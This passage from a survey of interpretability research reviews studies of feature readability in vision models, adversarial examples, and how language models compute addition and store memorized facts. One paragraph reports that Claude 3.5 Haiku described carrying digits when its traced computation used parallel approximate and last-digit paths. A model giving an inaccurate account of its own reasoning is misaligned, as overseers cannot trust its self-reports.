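If the curve is right, image models stronger than InceptionV1 should have clearer features, at least until they pass human level. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, including GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1). Most had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and two had trained on 400 million images with captions. The researchers thought scale might help because models trained on more data make decisions more like those of people, and larger models have more units, so they may need less superposition.

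They picked 84 units at random from each model. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Thirty people judged each unit, and more than 1,900 took part overall. In one version of the task the example images were photographs, and in the other a computer had generated them to activate the unit as strongly or as weakly as possible.

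Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were photographs, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. None of the newer models was clearer than GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, with no visible relationship to participants' scores. When the examples were computer-generated, participants did worse on every model, and their scores fell as the models' accuracy rose.

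The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with slightly less extreme ones, at the 99th percentile of activation, scores dropped sharply, and with computer-generated examples they fell nearly to chance. Participants could recognize what activated a unit most but had little idea how it behaved otherwise.

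Broader training seemed to change which layers people could interpret. In the two models trained on 400 million images, units in later layers tended to be clearer than units in earlier layers, with rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.64 between a layer's position and its score. For the same designs trained on ImageNet alone, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.26. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large training sets may make later layers clearer and early layers less clear, which an average over all layers would hide.

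### Solving the task by elimination

Participants can sometimes succeed at this task without knowing what a unit responds to. For example, if the weakly activating examples include corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other photograph is probably the right answer, whatever it shows. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Julien Colin and colleagues measured how much this matters by repeating the task for two of the nine models. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which show almost nothing about what activates it. If the task measured only understanding, people should have scored 50%.

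| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score in the original experiment | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |

The ResNet may therefore have led in the original experiment because its units are easy to guess by elimination. The ranking reverses when scores are measured relative to these baselines: the ResNet is 23 points above its baseline, and the transformer is 26 to 27 points above its own.

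The reversal depends on subtracting the baselines, though. The ResNet could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and the transformer about 46, and both gained about 57% of what was possible. The control is good evidence that small differences on the matching task mean little, but it doesn't show that the transformer is clearer. It also doesn't support the idea that scale helps, since no one has applied this kind of correction to the other seven models.

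### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that nobody can solve by elimination. Because of superposition, they also switched from testing single units to testing features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the last layer of each model.

The study compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised, meaning they learned from images with class labels. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that they can serve many purposes. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. One of the supervised models was a ViT-S, and the other five models were the larger ViT-B size.

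To test comparable features in every model, the researchers chose 559 photographs covering a wide range of ImageNet categories. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to each model's prediction, which gave about 500 to 1,300 different features per model. For each feature, participants saw a computer-generated image that activated it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active.

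In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score for this, called localizability, compares the click with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a heatmap value no higher than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m

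s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

A click on a spot of average activity always scores 0.5, whether the feature is active in one small patch or across half the image. If the average activity m is 0.6, a click where the activity p is 0.9 scores 0.875, and a click where p is 0.3 scores 0.25.

In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues use these descriptions to measure what they call semanticity in two ways. Plausibility is how well a description matches the image regions that activate the feature, as scored by a separate model that compares text with images. A description written for a different feature scores about 0.19. Agreement is how similar people's descriptions of the same feature are.

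About 440 people took part. The analysis used 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. The table gives the median for each model, with localizability multiplied by 100:

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | labels | labels | images | images | images and text | images and text |
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
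| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than the supervised ViT-B on all three measures of readability. People's confidence was a poor guide to readability, since they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest localizability and agreement of all the models.

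Flaws in the autoencoders don't seem to explain the gap. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each model and kept only the features that both autoencoders found, the two supervised models still scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability. The order of the models also stayed broadly the same when the researchers scored the clicks against heatmaps from a different method.

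The comparison may still favor the supervised models. The researchers chose features by their importance for ImageNet categories, and training on class labels presumably encourages features tied to categories people have names for. The foundation models also differ from the supervised ones in both data and training objective, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of broader data.

#### What went with readability

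Colin and colleagues conclude that readability is unrelated to how well a model performs. They found no significant correlation between readability and performance on any of three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, labeling each pixel of an image, and recognizing which parts of an image belong to the same object.

With only six models, however, a correlation must be about 0.81 or stronger to be statistically significant. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for classification and between −0.54 and −0.77 for labeling pixels. Only the object task gave correlations near zero. The results therefore count against the idea that better performance makes features clearer, but they don't rule out that it makes them less clear.

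Two other properties did go with readability. One was locality, which is how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap x with n pixels, the measure is

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With 100 pixels, H is 1 if a single pixel is active, about 0.56 if 25 are equally active and 0 if all of them are. Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a feature that is active only on a wheel gives people something definite to point at, while one that is active across a whole street scene leaves them guessing.

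There are two reasons to be cautious about these correlations. First, Colin and colleagues calculated locality from the same kind of heatmap that they showed to participants and used to score the clicks. Second, Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between the locality of a unit's activity and the unit's readability, though they compared single units, while Colin and colleagues compared the averages of whole models.

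The other property was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset of such judgments, the correlations with the three readability measures were about 0.85. On a second dataset, they were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as between butterfly species, did not predict readability.

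Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. That would put these models on the falling part of Olah's curve. But DINOv3 is one of the most capable of the six models, and its features are much clearer than DINOv2's on the pointing task. Its training was designed to promote local features. This suggests that the training objective matters and that high capability need not make features unreadable. The experiment covers only the last layer of six models of nearly the same size, so it can't establish the shape of the curve.

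### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Research on adversarial examples provides stronger evidence that an image classifier can generalize well by using patterns that make no sense to people. Adversarial examples are images that have been changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these errors occur because the classifier has learned something true about the data. Many researchers had seen the errors as flaws that better training would fix.

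Their argument relies on a distinction between features that are merely useful and features that are also robust. Suppose that there are two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, and that a feature f assigns a number to each image x. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, because it then tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

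where δ is any change small enough to be allowed. Suppose that the average of y · f(x) is 0.3, and that an invisible change can lower it by 0.5. The feature helps with ordinary images, but an attacker can bring the average down to −0.2, so that it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using such non-robust features because it doesn't take attacks into account.

To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify new images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked entirely mislabeled:

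1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They changed every training image very slightly so that this classifier put it in a different class.
3. They labeled each changed image with the new class. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now have the label "frog".
4. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they always changed a given class to the same wrong one, so that every dog, for example, became a "frog". They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes:

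| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result in the last row is the most striking because the visible features in those training images were paired with the wrong labels. A classifier that learned from those features would call every new dog a frog. To get 43.7% of new images right, it must have learned the invisible patterns and relied on them even when the visible ones indicated a different class.

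These patterns help a model generalize and are not a result of overfitting. An explanation of a dog classifier based on ears and tails would be easy to understand, but it would leave out patterns the classifier depends on. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

That conclusion may be too strong, because a pattern that nobody can see might still be easy to describe in other terms. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) discusses an experiment in which models learned to classify images from their high-frequency components alone, which look meaningless to people. The embedding of the modular-addition network also looked meaningless until researchers applied a Fourier transform.

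### Robust models look clearer but make more mistakes

Adversarial training discourages a model from using non-robust features. Instead of minimizing the loss on the original images, it minimizes the loss on the worst allowed change to each one:

average of max over δ of L(x + δ, y)

Robustly trained models look clearer in some respects. A classifier's gradient shows how changing each pixel would affect its output. Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier work that found robust models' gradients look more meaningful. They also proved, for a simple mathematical model with two classes, that robust training can bring the gradient closer to the direction from one class to the other.

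The human evidence is mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people understood units in nine models, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50. With computer-generated examples, people understood its units significantly better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. There was no such advantage with photographs, which still helped people much more than the generated examples did. Adversarial training may therefore make it easier to generate clear pictures of what a unit responds to without making the unit itself simpler.

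Robust training can also lower accuracy on unaltered images. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10. The ordinary one classified 94.1% of unaltered test images correctly and the robust one 87.8%. Under an attack that could change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps out of 255, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.7% and the robust one's to 61.6%. In this comparison, the ordinary network was more accurate on new, unaltered images but had less readable gradients. The trade-off isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which robust training produces a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier.

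### Replies and later tests

The journal *Distill* published several replies to Ilyas and colleagues. In the most direct challenge, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained for the same task. Standard adversarial examples caused a newly trained network to make the intended mistake 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Nakkiran's.

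Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed new classes. After training on the special adversarial examples, a network classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly and gave 75.9% of them the wrong label that training had paired with their visible content. It had learned nothing useful from the invisible changes. Even with standard adversarial examples, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible patterns had more influence than the invisible ones. With a different limit on the size of the changes, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, so which kind of pattern has more influence depends on how the experimenter makes the changes.

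Nakkiran also showed that overfitting alone can make a network vulnerable to small changes in its input. He trained networks to tell black squares from white ones, with slightly noisy pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 in each pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed after changes of 0.01, while one trained for a single pass through the data was robust. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs, only to claim that fixing bugs would not remove all of them.

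Visible patterns might also have leaked into the mislabeled training images. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random classes. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that leakage can happen, but noted that in the version with fixed classes the robust features point to the wrong answer. Leakage therefore can't explain why that version works.

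Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary images from a training set of unaltered images that are all mislabeled. Wallace regards the original result from Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues gave the example of a model that mislabels a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs. A second model trained on that mistake learns the same association, which is right often enough to be useful. If so, the errors carry information about the features the first model used, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had claimed.

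Later work has confirmed the main result and narrowed its meaning. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. To estimate how common Nakkiran's kind of adversarial example is, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and checked how much each altered image changed the copies' outputs. An image that barely changed them exploited a quirk of the attacked network rather than a pattern in the data. By their loosest criterion, 64% of successful attacks did this when pixels could change by at most one step out of 255, but only 0.2% did when pixels could change by up to eight.

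The invisible patterns are also harder to remove than they first appeared. Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset, meant to contain only the features a robust network uses, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. In Crawford and colleagues' version, such a classifier kept 42.2% accuracy when pixels could change by three steps, but only 2.0% when they could change by eight. They found that it had gone back to using non-robust features.

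Non-robust features may be less general than they look. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that these features are useful for supervised classification but much less useful for models that learn without labels, such as those that fill in hidden parts of an image. Robust and natural features were useful for both. The researchers therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one way of training. If so, a feature can generalize to new images but have little use outside the original task.

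#### Could superposition explain the fragility?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose one cause for both the clearer appearance and the lower accuracy of robust models. When features overlap, an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features whose combined interference has a large effect on the target. To prevent this, a network has to reduce the overlap, which makes its units easier to read but leaves room for fewer features, so it makes more mistakes.

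They tested this in small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features in a toy network to calculate which small input changes should do the most damage. A standard search for attacks found almost identical changes. Attacks on image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer also showed the expected pattern. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

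For ordinary image models, the evidence is indirect, because nobody can count their true features. Gorton and Lewis instead measured a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, assuming that more superposition makes activations harder to reconstruct. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust ResNet-18 networks more accurately than those of an ordinary one. But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee readable features. Among the six transformers that Colin and colleagues studied, the autoencoder for SigLIP was the most accurate, explaining about 90% of the variance, yet people found SigLIP's features among the hardest to locate and describe. The autoencoder for the supervised ViT-B explained about 72%, and its features were the easiest to locate.

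## Addition in large language models: one algorithm or many partial rules

Image models are a hard test for interpretability because nobody knows the correct rule for recognizing a dog, whereas the rule for addition is known. Researchers have a nearly complete account of how one small network trained only to add does so. Language models also learn to add, but from text that is mostly about other things.

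Three research groups have studied how large language models add numbers. One found a collection of rules of thumb, another found the same rotation around circles seen in the small network, and the third found two calculations running in parallel.

### Hundreds of partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token, and kept only those the model answered correctly. They used ablation to find which components affected the answer, replacing one component's activations with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =".

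In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text. The neuron blocks in the second half of the network then produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues scored this circuit by

F = (s(circuit) − s(nothing)) / (s(whole model) − s(nothing))

where s is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, with everything outside the named part set to its average activation. If s is 0.5 with nothing left intact, 0.98 with the circuit and 1 with the whole model, F is 0.96. That was also the average score over the four operations. Within each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough.

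The researchers plotted the activation of each of these neurons over many pairs of numbers. One neuron responded to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result had a particular remainder. No such neuron can single out 158 alone, but each raises the scores of a set of candidates that includes it, so their combined effect gives 158 the highest score.

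A program then compared the neurons with a list of such rules. It counted a neuron as matching a rule when the problems that most strongly activated the neuron overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. The researchers had written the list after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that it reflects categories people find natural.

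Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other rules still supported the right answer. Neurons can also miss cases that their rule covers. For example, a neuron for even first numbers may not respond to 226. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

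Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized list of sums. Each heuristic covers many problems, so it is more general than a memorized sum, but none covers the whole task.

They also checked saved copies of Pythia-6.9B for a change of method during training. The rules accumulated gradually, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. They found no sign of a switch like the one in grokking. However, their earliest copy came from step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model could already do arithmetic well, so they would have missed an earlier switch.

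### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, together with Llama3.1-8B. They started with how a model represents numbers rather than with what its neurons do. When they applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360, waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added a period of 100, which was also strong and suits a decimal number system. The activations also contained a component that grew roughly in a straight line with the number. A line combined with circles makes a helix:

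helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

The bracket contains nine numbers, and the matrix C places them in the model's activation space.

As in the small network, adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |
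| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | last digit 5 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |

On the circle with period 100, neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10, they are 36° apart, but 85 and 95 share a position. Together, the two circles can distinguish 95 from both its neighbors and 85, and the straight-line component can separate 95 from 195.

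Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this structure. They changed the first number in a sum, inserted activations for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The full activations raised it by 8.34 and the fitted helix by 7.21, about 86% as much. A standard nine-dimensional summary of the activations raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the circles to add. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the standard summary (5.16 against 6.65), so the model's representation of numbers must have other structure.

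In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The neuron blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer. How these layers combine the two helices is still unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the layers use the trigonometric identities, but could not isolate that step. The step matters because the "clock" and "pizza" networks both put numbers on circles and differ only in how they combine those numbers.

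The account is also less exact for GPT-J's neurons than for those in the small modular-addition network. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced those neurons' inputs with fitted lines and waves, the model kept about 75% of that performance. In the small network, replacing 433 neurons with formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

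Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how a commercial Anthropic model computes the same sum. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another while a model processes one prompt.

The first step is to train a second network that imitates the model's neuron blocks using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, the researchers keep the model's own attention patterns and add a correction wherever the imitation is inaccurate. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

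influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The researchers remove the weak connections from the graph, sort the remaining features into groups by hand and label the groups. Because the graph describes the imitation, they check it by suppressing the same features in the real model.

For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths:

| | Approximate size | Last digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
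| Inputs | about 36, about 60 | ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Combination | "near 36 plus near 60" | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Result | near 92 | ends in 5 |

One path gives only an approximate sum, about 92, and the other gives only the last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The features in the middle row work like entries in a table. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people do. Memorization is thus part of a method that works on all two-digit sums, and it doesn't make the method hard to interpret, because the table is small and its entries are easy to name.

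Experiments on the model support the split into two paths. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for 9 should then have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph is better for predicting which part of the answer will change than for predicting the new digit.

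The table entries also work in text that looks nothing like arithmetic. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. Counting 36 volumes from 1959 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998. This is better evidence of generalization than a correct answer to 36 + 59, which may well have been in the training text. A person can still say what the feature does, even though it generalizes this far.

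The model's explanation did not match the graph. When the researchers asked how it had found 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from human-written text, separately from learning to add.

#### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They based this figure on their impression rather than a scoring procedure, and there seems to be no updated figure. Their published examples come from the successes, and they say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

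One cause of failure is that the graphs take attention as given, so they show that information moved from one word to another but not why. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds this explanation to the graphs and calls this a significant qualitative improvement that makes new kinds of analysis possible.

The result may also depend on the choice of imitation network, since different networks may divide the same computation in different ways. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found hints of this when it applied the method to the language model GPT-2's known circuit for judging whether one number is greater than another, though it also recovered interesting structure.

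### Do the three accounts conflict?

The accounts conflict less than they appear to. One of Anthropic's two paths gives the approximate size of the sum and resembles the circle with period 100, while the other gives the last digit and resembles the circle with period 10. Many of the rules of thumb are also compatible with the circles. A neuron that responds when a wave of period 10 is near its peak will respond to sums with particular last digits, so a researcher could describe it either as part of a wave or as a rule about last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the coordinates in which the models represent numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do with them.

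Researchers still disagree about whether a single formula covers most of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues consider waves only part of a more complex mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features that a few waves can't describe, such as those for numbers that begin with particular digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model may combine the clock method with others.

The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, which solved 98.0% of the addition problems, than in GPT-J (80.5%) or Pythia-6.9B (77.2%). The helix account therefore fits the most accurate model least well, though with only three models this may be a coincidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the helix matters less in Llama because its neurons work differently.

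The percentages attached to these accounts measure different things:

| Account | What the researchers measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial rules, Llama3-8B | Performance kept by the circuit alone | 96% |
| Partial rules, Llama3-8B | Important neurons that match a rule | 91% |
| Helix, GPT-J | Effect of the fitted helix, relative to the full activations | 86% |
| Helix, GPT-J | Performance kept with fitted neuron inputs | about 75% |
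| Attribution graphs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts of all kinds that gave satisfying insight | about 25% |

The 96% shows that the researchers found the right parts of the network, but not what those parts do. The 91% shows that most of the neurons have a label, but a label that fits 60% of a neuron's strongest responses leaves the other 40% unexplained. The 75% comes closest to testing a full explanation. However, the wrong formula for the "pizza" network also explained about 75% of the variance in the logits. Although the two measures differ, a score of about 75% doesn't rule out another mechanism.

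### Exceptions that depend on the rule

Training text also contains wrong sums, and a model can memorize them. *Reason to Rote* studied how this happens in small transformers trained from scratch. One task was four-digit addition with 40,000 training examples, 5% of which had random answers that were wrong in every digit. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

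The network learned the rule before it memorized the wrong answers, which is the reverse of the order in grokking. By step 4,000 it gave the true sum for nearly all the mislabeled examples, although it had never seen those answers. After about step 5,000 it began to give the wrong answers from its training data instead.

The network kept calculating the right answers even after it had memorized the wrong ones. Just before the last layer, the logit lens showed the first digit of the true sum for about 50% of the mislabeled examples and the memorized digit for about 10%. After the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, behaved similarly when trained from scratch on the same task.

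The researchers then compared the neurons before and after memorization. One neuron responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, much like the range rules in Llama3-8B. The network had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, when the true sum is 7564. The neuron's activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18 for that pair while its overall pattern stayed the same, so the network had stored the exception partly by weakening an existing rule for a single input.

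In *Reason to Rote*, the circuit for the general rule was often contained in the circuit for memorized material. This is a problem for a natural safety plan, which is to delete the memorizing circuit and keep a model that follows the rule, because the deletion would often remove the rule too. Deleting only the parts outside the general circuit would miss exceptions stored as small changes in shared neurons. A researcher also can't explain a memorized answer without first explaining the rule it modifies.

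A second task showed the same dependence. The networks answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require finding the mentor first. When the researchers removed information about the mentor from the activations, the networks became worse at giving memorized wrong answers, even though recalling an answer to the whole question doesn't require finding the mentor. The effect was milder than on correct answers to new questions.

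Researchers can still separate memorization from generalization if they have a copy of the network saved before it memorized anything. When they inserted that copy's neuron activations into the finished addition network, it lost most of its memorized answers, and its accuracy on new sums returned to 100%. The insertion undoes small changes across many neurons rather than removing one part of the network.

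In the modular-addition network of Doshi and colleagues, by contrast, the rule and the exceptions were in largely separate neurons. That network had a different architecture, and 35% of its training data had wrong labels instead of 5%. Nobody has tested which difference matters.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot use

Memorized material can also be easy to find inside a model that fails to generalize from it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) finetuned language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts that were almost all new to them. A model might learn that embryos express the gene IGFBP3, and that the drug Mecasermin targets this gene. The researchers then asked the model which drug targets a gene that embryos express.

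The models recalled at least 97% of the individual facts but answered only 5 to 18% of the combined questions. To find out why, Dai and colleagues copied the activations for the entity named in the question (here, the embryo) from one layer to another within the same model. This adds no information from outside. For Qwen-2.5-7B and the biomedical facts, the results were:

| Condition | Combined questions answered |
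| --- | --- |
| No change | 12.4% |
| Activations from an unrelated fact | 19.4% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 39.0% |
| Activations moved between layers | 50.4% |

Across all the models and both subjects, moving the activations multiplied accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. These are upper bounds, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the most effective layers. The best moves were from early or late layers to middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model had stored the fact, but in layers where its multi-step reasoning could not use it.

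They also turned this into a training method. Alongside the usual loss, the model minimized

‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

which pulls an entity's activations in a middle layer toward those in a later one. Accuracy on combined questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20% in two Llama models, while recall stayed the same. This supports their diagnosis, because the method changed where the information was available without training on any combined questions.

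These results mean that a method can correctly identify information in a model's activations and still be misleading about what the model will do. A method that reads a late layer could recover the new fact, although the model usually can't reason with it. In *Reason to Rote*, the logit lens recovered the true sum from a network that was about to give the wrong one.

### Is disorder the price of capability?

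Language models may be hard to interpret because a capable model has to be disorderly, or because ordinary training doesn't favor order. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers help distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI trained them on computer code and tested them on simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

The sparse models were compared with ordinary models that had the same loss on the training task as a whole, so weaker performance does not explain their much smaller circuits. At least at this scale, models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in how tangled their circuits are.

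At a fixed size, a more orderly model is still less capable, but making a sparse model larger can make up for the loss. This fits the theory of superposition, in which sharing neurons saves space. This evidence suggests that disorder comes more from keeping a model compact than from making it capable.

It is unclear how far this extends. The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, while GPT-J has 6 billion parameters in total. Their tasks, such as handling quotation marks, were also much simpler than most of what a language model does, and harder tasks such as legal reasoning may not have small circuits.

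Ordinary models may also be less tangled than they seem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies using the model's own neurons instead of learned features, and got similar results. But single neurons still tend to be harder to label than learned features, so a short list of neurons may not be a readable explanation.

### What changed between the small network and the large ones

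At least three differences could account for why researchers can explain the small modular-addition network almost completely but not the language models. The language models learned from much broader data, they are far larger, and their training put less pressure on them to settle on a single rule for addition. None of these studies varied one of these factors while holding the other two fixed.

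The networks in *Reason to Rote* suggest that a model's size and breadth of training don't fully explain why it learns partial rules. They had as few as four layers and learned only addition, but they still contained neurons that responded to ranges of sums, like those in Llama3-8B. The comparison isn't exact, because these networks read numbers digit by digit and did ordinary rather than modular addition.

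Size may even make some features more general. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on a paragraph with those active on its translation. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially when the two languages use different alphabets. A feature for an idea in several languages is not tied to particular words, but the greater overlap doesn't show that the larger model's features are easier to understand.

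Pressure toward a single rule plausibly explains the rest of the difference. The small network trained on the same 3,800 or so sums thousands of times, while weight decay removed whatever the rule made unnecessary. In a language model's training data, sums are scattered among other text, and once the model's partial rules get most of them right, replacing those rules would improve its predictions only slightly. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that language models may overfit to simple strategies they learn early, and say it is unclear whether regularization would help. Testing this would require training the same language model on the same text with different amounts of regularization and checking whether its partial rules merge into one.

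## Probes: when the reading method itself overfits

Some of the methods used to read networks are trained models themselves, so they can overfit too. The simplest is the probe. In its linear form, it computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is a vector of activations and p gives a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the network alone. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, which lets it combine activations in more complicated ways. The result is the probe's accuracy on inputs it wasn't trained on.

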